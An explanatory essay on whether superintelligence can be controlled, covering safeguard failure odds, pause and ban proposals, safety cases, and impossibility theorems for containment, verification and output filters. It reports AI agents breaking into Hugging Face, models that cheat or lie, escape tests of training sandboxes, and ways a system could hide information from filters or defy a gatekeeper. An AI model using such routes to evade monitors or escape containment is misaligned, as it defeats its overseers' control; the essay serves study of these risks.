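The disagreement is about whether correction could keep up with drift. Nobody has measured either, because machinery of this kind does not exist, so the argument describes a plausible danger rather than a logical certainty. It also applies only once machines can maintain themselves without people. Some critics call the problem practical rather than logical, but Ellen makes the good point that a problem nobody can solve in practice is reason enough to hold back.

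### How long control would have to last

Even if control does not wear off, a small chance of failure each year adds up to a large one over a long enough time. Yampolskiy says the same of security systems in general: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

If safeguards have a fixed risk of failing each year, and one year does not affect the next, they will almost certainly fail eventually. When the yearly chance of failure is p, the chance of at least one failure in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the safeguards in the earlier example, with a yearly chance of 1 per cent, this is about 63 per cent over a century. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent over a century and about 63 per cent over a thousand years.

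The natural reply is that safeguards and the institutions that run them might improve with experience, as airliners have. The risk would then fall over time instead of staying fixed, which would lead to a very different result.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of failure within 100 years | Chance of failure within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 per cent | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
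| Fixed at 0.1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Starts at 1 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Starts at 1 per cent and rises by a hundredth each year | 82 per cent | Practically 100 per cent |

If the risk falls by 5% each year, it soon becomes so small that later centuries add almost nothing to the total risk. The failure will then probably never come, however long one waits.

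It is hard to say which row is realistic. Yampolskiy expects AI failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems become more capable, which would favour the last row. For the risk to fall, safeguards would have to improve faster than the system they restrain. But the table counts only failures from which people cannot recover, while his prediction about safety mechanisms includes failures that somebody notices and repairs. People could therefore survive for a very long time even if every safeguard fails in some way at some time.

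### What twenty years without a solution show

Ellen compares the search for a safe way to build such systems with the search for perpetual motion. For centuries, inventors built machines that were supposed to run forever. Each one failed, and each failure seemed to call for a better design. A researcher who tries one alignment method after another could be in the same position without knowing it.

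The comparison with perpetual motion is a useful warning, but it cannot show that the search is hopeless. People also failed for centuries to build a flying machine, as Ellen acknowledges. The discovery of physical laws, rather than the number of failed machines, settled that perpetual motion is impossible. A similar case against controlling superintelligence would need a law or theorem that covers the systems people would actually build.

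Researchers have worked on the control problem for about twenty years, mostly in small numbers. How much their failure tells us depends on how likely they were to succeed by now if a solution exists. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists. If she gave researchers a 10 per cent chance of finding an existing solution within twenty years, their failure should lower her estimate that one exists to about 47 per cent. If she gave them an 80 per cent chance, her estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. The 10 per cent figure seems more reasonable, given that far more mathematicians spent over 350 years on Fermat's last theorem before Andrew Wiles proved it.

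Yampolskiy quotes two researchers who take a similar view. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, thinks that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is unless they lead to a proof that it is impossible. Yudkowsky said he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving the problem if it had 200 years and could fail without penalty, but he worries that neither condition holds.

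### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy says that the burden of proof lies on anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. Yudkowsky, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, also puts a heavy burden on anyone who claims that it is impossible. Such a claim covers every approach that anyone will ever think of, and one working design would refute it.

Yampolskiy and his critics are both right to ask for strong support, because the claim that the control problem can be solved and the claim that it cannot are both strong. But Yampolskiy overreaches when he says that only a mathematical proof that AI safety is possible could definitively disprove his findings. A critic who finds a gap in his argument has shown that he did not prove impossibility, even if she has not shown that a solution exists.

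Whether the control problem can be solved remains an open question. When Yampolskiy reviewed the literature for his 2022 paper, he found no proof or rigorous argument that it can, only opinions and estimates. One of the more detailed estimates came from the researcher Tobias Baumann, who put the chance of aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at 90 per cent, or 80 per cent after allowing for the views of others. Baumann argued that designers can build an AI however they like, that only one of many possible approaches has to work, and that the problem is an engineering challenge in which nobody is working against them. The same arguments could be made for trying to build a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, so they do not show that a solution exists.

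The existence of a solution is therefore still an assumption, and the odds depend on it. In the earlier illustration, the chance that a solution exists was 0.8. If it is 0.5 instead and the other figures stay the same, R, the chance of a working solution, falls from 0.32 to 0.20, and the chance of a good outcome falls from about 0.52 to 0.44.

Ellen suggests that funders who have spent tens of millions of dollars looking for a solution should spend a few million finding out whether one is possible, because the answer would be valuable either way. Christiano sees no strong evidence that the problem is impossible to solve, but he thinks a proof of impossibility would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an AI they cannot align.

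## The view that superintelligence should not be built until control is shown

A proof that nobody can control a superintelligence would be a strong reason not to build one, but many people think there is already enough reason without such a proof. They reject the only-route assumption and think developers can choose not to build a superintelligence, and should not build one until somebody has shown that people could control it.

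### Why doubt is enough

Someone could hold this view while being certain that the control problem has a solution. In the earlier illustration, raising the chance that a solution exists from 0.8 to 1 raises R, the chance of a working solution, only to 0.40, and the chance of a good outcome only to 0.58. In the other 42 per cent of cases, researchers find the solution too late or developers fail to use it, and the safeguards then fail.

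Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, make this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment in time, but they do not try to prove it, because they think it is enough that success is "far from guaranteed". They point out that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The 10 per cent figure summarises opinions and is not a measurement, but even a 1 per cent risk would be higher than any regulator would allow in a power station.

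*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) considers how much of this risk a benevolent planner, deciding for everyone, would accept in return for faster growth. If the risk of extinction cannot fall to zero, a planner with a realistic dislike of risk may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The result reverses only if greater wealth can keep making people better off without limit, because a rich enough future could then make up for a large chance of extinction.

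### Building, waiting and never building

There are three broad options, and how each turns out depends on whether the control problem has a solution.

| Option | If a solution exists | If no solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Build, and rely on research | Goes well if researchers find the solution in time and developers use it, or if safeguards hold | Goes well only if safeguards hold for as long as the system runs |
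| Wait until developers can show control | People get the benefits later, and lose them in the meantime | Nobody builds it, unless people wrongly conclude that they can control it |
| Never build | People lose the benefits for good | People avoid the danger |

Let v be the value of a future without superintelligence, on a scale where a catastrophe is 0 and a superintelligence under control is 1. Building at once is worth 0.524 on the earlier figures, and never building is worth v. Good, who thought human survival depended on superintelligence, would have put v close to 0. Someone who thinks humanity could do well without superintelligence might put v at 0.9.

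Suppose v is 0.5, so that building at once is slightly better than never building, and that waiting raises two probabilities. The chance that researchers find a solution, if one exists, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance that developers recognise and use it rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The chance of a controlled superintelligence is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. In the remaining cases nobody builds one, which adds 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.158. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.84, and it remains the best option unless the delay destroys more than about 38 per cent of that value. This assumes that the delay holds and that nobody mistakes a faulty solution for a working one.

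Waiting also looks better than never building, because it leads to the same result if no solution exists and a better one if a solution does. The main reason to prefer a permanent ban is distrust of the people who would decide when to lift a temporary one. A company that would earn a fortune once it had shown control will be tempted to accept a weak demonstration.

### What the main proposals ask for

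Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made an early case for holding back in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired magazine in April 2000. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. His answer was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He took hope from the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. He did not propose a test for when work on the relinquished technologies could resume.

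In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tamlyn Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy wanted AI companies to prove their products safe before releasing them, so that the public would not have to prove them unsafe. Drug companies already work under a similar rule, since a regulator can keep a new pill off the market without showing that it is poisonous. Hunt and Yampolskiy called for a pause, writing that "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence." They also believe that control is impossible. If they are right, no company could ever meet their demand and the pause would never end. But someone who thinks control is possible could accept the same rule and expect a company to satisfy it one day.

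The best-known proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The public could therefore refuse a superintelligence that scientists thought was safe. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. Early supporters included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

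The statement is short enough for people with very different politics to sign, but it leaves out who would judge whether a consensus was broad or public support was strong. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause people had asked for in 2023.

MIRI's proposals are more detailed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues then drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once several conditions hold:

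- Alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- There are strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious project under worldwide monitoring is ready to do the work.

People often call all of these proposals "bans" or "pauses", but they differ in when they would end. A permanent ban never ends, a conditional ban ends when developers have shown what the condition requires, and a fixed-length pause ends on a set date regardless of what anyone has learned. A slowdown, such as a rule that makes each new model take longer to release, gives researchers more time, but superintelligence could still arrive before they have a solution. Joy's relinquishment comes closest to a permanent ban, while the Statement and the draft treaty are conditional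 bans.

### What people could build instead

Supporters of a ban do not usually want to stop all work on AI. Many of the hoped-for benefits, such as new medicines, might come from narrow systems that do one kind of task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. It does not make plans, so it does not raise the control problem. Narrow systems can still be dangerous if misused, since a program that designs drugs might also design poisons. But people already have some experience of regulating dangerous tools.

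The draft treaty makes exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and would let people keep using current AI models. It would also allow new general systems if the computation used to train them stays below a limit. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations.

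Computing power is only a rough guide to what a system can do. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year as methods improve. After five years, a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a system that would take 243 times as much computing power to produce today. The treaty would therefore also stop some research into better methods, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea.

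Limiting capability directly would require someone to measure it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (December 2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal by OpenAI to limit how far future systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, and the limits would move as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds would be or how a developer could pass them.

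### Safety cases as a test

Requiring developers to show control first is workable only if people can tell when a developer has done so. One way to make this testable is to require a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries in which accidents can kill people.

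A safety case for an aircraft's brakes might begin with the claim that the aircraft can stop on a wet runway. The manufacturer would support this with test results and an argument that the tests cover the runways the aircraft will use. A critic can challenge any part of the case, for instance by pointing out that nobody tested the brakes on ice. A safety case does not have to be a mathematical proof, so Yampolskiy's point that complete certainty is impossible would not rule one out.

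OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. The proposed requirement is therefore weaker for now than those in aviation and nuclear power.

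Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the process would work. The training team argues that its alignment training, isolation and monitoring are good enough. Another team member then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team must answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

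By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company accepted that this slows releases, and had already held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not sure the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully applying them would put the company "miles ahead" of where developers were then.

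The guidelines fall well short of what supporters of a ban want, since the people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI tests the sealed-off systems in which it trains new models by having its strongest existing models try to escape from them. If they fail, that is good evidence that similar models cannot escape, but weaker evidence that a much more capable one cannot. A safety case for a superintelligence would need to show why such results apply to it, and nobody has yet written that argument.

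### The lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or around 62 million a year, most of them from illness and old age. If a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would lead to a great many preventable deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore thinks building one is more like risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, the comparison Hunt and Yampolskiy make.

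His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people today have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

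(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

He then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting removes 5 percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die of other causes, so waiting is worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19 per cent, and another year would remove just under 2 points, which no longer makes up for the deaths. In general the best delay is

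t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the starting risk, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success, here 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20 per cent | Starting risk 50 per cent | Starting risk 80 per cent |
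|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1 per cent | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the top row, where research makes no progress, the best choice in this model is to launch at once even when there is a 95 per cent chance that everyone dies. This is because a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years on average, which is more than 40. The result is hard to accept, since few people would take that bet with their own lives, let alone everyone else's.

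Bostrom's later models allow for the fact that most people value their next ten years more than ten years in the distant future, and this changes the answers a great deal. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once, but if each extra year of a long life also matters a little less than the one before, it is to wait 4.4 years. The models show that delay has a downside, but they do not settle how long to wait.

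Bostrom's analysis also deliberately counts only people who are alive now, though he notes his earlier finding that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations if the delays made extinction less likely. Hunt and Yampolskiy do count future generations, which might continue for billions of years. Someone who agrees with them will accept much longer delays because, although deaths during a delay are a terrible loss, extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later.

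The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient decides about her own operation, whereas a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everybody, including people who would refuse. A comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. Bostrom himself says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

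Narrow systems could also make the risk of dying while waiting much lower. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without a superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. The argument from lives lost is therefore strongest if only a superintelligence can defeat ageing, and nobody knows whether that is true.

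### Whether safety research needs the real system

Another objection is that a ban would stop researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system ready to launch, because researchers could study that system directly instead of guessing from weaker models. He imagines very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

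Researchers do learn things from new models that they could not have learned from old ones, but this benefit depends on being able to contain the system while they study it. In 2015, Bostrom himself warned that people should not be confident of keeping a superintelligence locked up forever. His plan requires containment only for a brief pause, but it is still more plausible if the pause comes at around human level, when containment might still work, than after the system has become superintelligent.

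Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a system will become dangerous during training. Once a dangerous system exists, governments would have to control everyone who could run it and everyone who might train another. They also point out that researchers have not solved easier problems in existing models. Users can still trick these models into breaking their rules, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. Alignment researchers would therefore have plenty to do during a halt, though they might eventually run out of things to learn from weaker models.

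The Statement would allow more of this research than the treaty would. It would prohibit only superintelligence, so developers could build and study human-level systems.

### A standard that nobody may ever meet

A ban on superintelligence until control is shown could become permanent by accident. Scientists rarely agree completely, and some would probably object to any proposed solution. Bostrom worries that each generation of leaders could find a reason to extend a moratorium a little longer.

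A standard that nobody meets would rightly prevent superintelligence from being built if the control problem has no solution, but too strict a standard could deprive people of centuries of better life if a solution exists. Supporters of a ban can reduce this danger by agreeing in advance on how much risk they would accept, so that a determined sceptic could not keep demanding stronger proof. The Statement's "broad" consensus already allows for some dissent. Scher and colleagues say that leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of different lengths of pause, and that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

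Even after people agree on an acceptable level of risk, they need evidence to distinguish systems that meet it from those that do not. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a given chance of causing a catastrophe has the same chance of failing each safety test. If the risk stayed fixed and the tests were independent, a system with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass five tests in a row about 95 per cent of the time, and one with a 20 per cent chance would do so about a third of the time. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but to show that the risk is below 1 per cent, developers would need hundreds of them or a good understanding of why the system behaves as it does.

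## Whether the impossibility proofs apply to systems anyone would build

A mathematical proof that a system is safe would be better than hundreds of passed tests, because it could cover situations nobody had tried. But mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can answer certain questions about programs, and several writers therefore conclude that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence. The classical theorems are beyond dispute, but how much they matter depends on whether they cover the systems developers would build.

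### Programs that may never stop

Some computer programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish.

Running the program does not always settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year might finish tomorrow or never. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and acts only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether the program will ever act.

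Turing proved that no checker can solve the halting problem for every program. If one could, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would halt when given its own text. The contrary program then does the opposite, running forever if the result is "halts" and halting if the result is "runs forever". When the contrary program is given its own text, either result is wrong, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

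Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For instance, no checker can decide for every program whether that program accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than 100 lines, which anyone can check.

### The containment theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied these ideas to AI, and a journal published their argument in 2021. They generously assume that programmers could write down a perfect set of control rules. They then ask whether a checker could decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm people. Their proof that it could not has five steps:

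1. Suppose such a checker exists.
2. Take any computation T, and write a program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. This program harms people if T halts. If T runs forever, the program never reaches the harmful part.
4. The checker's verdict on the program therefore reveals whether T halts.
5. The same trick works for every T, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

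Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the problem of containing it.

"Containing" a system here means stopping it whenever it would do harm and letting it act whenever it would not. A sealed bunker that let nothing out would not count, because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a checker that always gives an answer and never wrongly approves or rejects a program. It leaves open a checker that approves only the programs it can prove safe. Such a checker would refuse some harmless programs but would never approve a harmful one.

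The theorem also leaves open whether people can verify a particular system. In an essay on whether anyone can predict advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no method can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build calculators that work.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that this kind of verification suits only restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. A superintelligence would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input, and they think it could not solve humanity's hardest problems without this generality. But a system that can run any computation need not make its harmful actions depend on the result. They quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could resolve to hurt someone if a certain calculation ever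 finished, so no general checker could decide whether he is dangerous, but a prison could still hold him.

Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people use ordinary software without proof that it is safe. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, and nobody worries about it. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. They are right, but mainly because ordinary software does not look for gaps in its safeguards. In Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, but it is easy to construct one on purpose, and a superintelligence with unwelcome goals might do so.

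### A safe program with a short proof

Consider the software for a hospital pump that must never give a patient more than 10 millilitres of a drug:

1. Read the dose that the nurse has requested.
2. Repeat ten times: if the pump has given less than the requested dose, give 1 millilitre.
3. Stop.

The loop runs ten times and gives at most 1 millilitre each time, so the total cannot exceed 10 millilitres, whatever number a nurse types. The proof is easy because the program fixes the number of repetitions in advance.

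Now suppose someone adds an instruction to run a computation T, and to give another 1,000 millilitres if T halts. Whether the pump is safe then depends on whether T halts, which could be as hard to settle as the question about even numbers and primes. An engineer can prevent an overdose without knowing whether T halts, by fitting a counter that shuts the valve after 10 millilitres.

### Machines that always halt

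*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building each AI system from parts with proven properties and forcing it to stop after a limited number of steps. A basic neural network already stops, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so in principle someone could prove it safe by testing every possible input. But the number of possible inputs doubles with each added bit, and 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, allow more inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

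Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as the system produces it. A "judge" program approves the output or replaces it with a harmless default. This is harder with AI agents, which run a language model repeatedly in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter to stop the loop. They accept that halting does not make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty is defining the judge. Limiting a program's computing time also does not limit its effects, since a program that runs for a minute can send an email whose effects last for years.

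Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to this proposal in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system, but shows that the check is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists do not expect to find a fast method for such problems. A system that rewrites itself also needs a guarantee that covers whatever it turns into. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. He concludes that only a narrow system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have a lasting certificate of safety.

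That conclusion goes further than the theorem. If the pump's software rewrote itself every night but could not alter the counter on the valve, the 10-millilitre limit would still hold. Nobody has found an equivalent of the counter for a superintelligence, which could do harm in many ways that do not depend on any single component.

### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a more ambitious plan, which resembles Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme. A world model predicts the effects of the system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The halting problem does not rule out this plan, because developers could refuse to use any system they could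 not verify.

A guarantee of this kind can be relied on only if the model is accurate and the specification rules out the harmful outcomes. The proof about the pump assumes that the valve releases 1 millilitre at a time. If a worn valve releases 3, the patient could receive 30 millilitres, even though every step of the proof is correct. If the patient is a child for whom 5 millilitres is dangerous, the pump could stay within its limit and still harm her.

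Engineers can allow for wear on the valve by assuming the worst they think possible, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends overestimating effects in this way where feasible. The model only has to describe the effects that matter for safety, not the whole world. A pump has few such effects, but those of a superintelligence that gave advice, traded and did research would include how people and markets respond to it, and the consequences of discoveries that nobody has made yet.

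*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". AI systems can learn a world model from data instead, but a learned model may be accurate on average and still unsafe to plan with. Yu (2026) explains in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in what a system observes or remembers can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. Planning can make such errors worse, because a planner looks for the action with the best predicted result and so tends to choose actions whose results the model overestimates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simpler symbolic model alongside the learned one, so that a verifier can reason about it and detect departures from the specification. This proposal is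 a research agenda, though some of its components exist.

Another reason large neural networks are hard to verify is that nobody has a formula for some of the properties that matter, such as harm. Developers can prove simpler facts about them. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that estimates how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. Its designers can guarantee that the estimate lies between 0 and 1 by adding a final step that forces it into that range. They cannot prove in the same way that the estimate is right, because nobody has a formula for what cats look like.

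The Singapore Consensus suggests a partial way round this, in which an AI system turns some of what it has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. Some of what it learns could not be written this way. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but she cannot write down how she recognises her mother. The guarantees might therefore cover only some parts of a system.

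### What checkers and filters can establish

Pérez-Acle examines a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run and must base every decision on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. It may take as long as it needs to find that evidence, but what it can establish depends on the rule.

| Rule | Can it identify every violation? | Can it identify every program that complies? |
|---|---|---|
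| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these rules, applied to a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but in the worst case only at about the cost of running the program |

If a program ever takes a forbidden action, someone who watches for long enough will see it, but a program that has behaved well so far might still misbehave at the next step. Leaks of secret information are harder to detect. If a program has published a word when given one secret and nothing when given another, it may have leaked information, or the second run may just be slow and publish the same word later.

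However, a gatekeeper does not have to judge every program. Pérez-Acle proves that it can always reach an acceptable verdict if a machine can decide membership in some set of programs that includes everything the gatekeeper must admit and nothing it must refuse. A hospital that uses 30 pump programs could prove those 30 safe and reject the rest. This approach would work less well with a superintelligence, whose plans might be very complex. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy once the cases pass a certain level of complexity. A cautious gatekeeper might therefore have to refuse many of the plans that made the system worth building.

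Many companies instead use filters, which block suspicious prompts or answers without proving anything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that have no access to the internals of the language model they protect. Its two main results assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many computers working at once.

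The first result is about filtering prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of harmful ones and a language model that acts on them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The second result is about filtering answers. For every language model, there is another, about equally fast, whose answers are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can tell the two models' answers apart, even if it runs for longer than the model. A filter is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the task.

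Both results show that such models exist, but not that any current chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in the result about prompts may behave in a contrived way, and they construct the standard of harm in the result about answers to fit the proof. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks. This matters more for a superintelligence, which might be able to design its own ways of hiding information. It is a good reason to look inside a model as well as filter its prompts and answers, though it does not make filters useless.

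### How much communication agreement needs

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a matter of people and AI systems reaching agreement. Suppose that N agents, some human and some artificial, must agree about M tasks, and that each task has at most D possible states. They agree on a task if their estimates of its value differ by no more than ε, and the chance that they fail to agree on all the tasks is at most δ. Nayebi proves that they can always manage this with

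O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages

and that in the worst case they need at least

Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits.

The O and the Ω mean that the formulas leave out constant factors.

D can be enormous. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰, and nobody could exchange that many messages. But D appears only in the upper bound, which is a number of messages that is enough, so a quicker method might exist. The lower bound grows much more slowly. For one person and one AI system with 1,000 tasks and an ε of 0.01, it is roughly 27,000 bits before the constant factor, or about a page of text. It becomes unmanageable only if there are unmanageably many tasks or agents.

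The upper bound also assumes that the agents are fully rational, have unlimited computing power and report their estimates accurately. Nayebi finds that limited computing power and noisy messages can make agreement exponentially slower. An AI system that only pretended to agree would pose a different problem, which no number of messages would necessarily solve.

### Systems that react to predictions

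If a waiter tells a customer that she is going to order tea, she can order coffee to prove him wrong. An AI system that could work out what its overseers predict it will do might likewise do something else.

Pérez-Acle makes this idea exact with a defiant program that runs the gatekeeper on its own text, takes a forbidden action if the verdict is "permitted", and otherwise does nothing. A gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program cannot approve this one. The program therefore does nothing, so it is safe, and the gatekeeper has failed to approve a safe program.

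A time limit helps, but it does not make the check quick. If programs may run for only T steps, the gatekeeper can check each one by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that, on a standard model of a computer, any gatekeeper that is always right must take time roughly proportional to T on some program. If its verdict came much sooner, the defiant program would have time left to contradict it. Without a time limit, even a machine with 300 bits of memory could run for about 10⁹⁰ steps before repeating itself, so a check that is always right could take an impossibly long time.

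Refusing the defiant program does no harm, since it would have done nothing useful. Engineers can also run a program without first predicting what it will do, using a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks forbidden actions. In the worst case, sandboxing takes about as long as the fastest check that is always right. Engineers need to know which actions to forbid and to build a sandbox that the program cannot escape.

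Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a broader but less formal argument:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because it has to weigh the reasons first.
2. If people had a method that could predict for certain whether a system would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply the method to itself and predict the result of its deliberation.
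3. So there is no such method.

The second premise assumes the method is simpler than the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a more complex method would probably be intelligent itself, so people would have to predict the method too.

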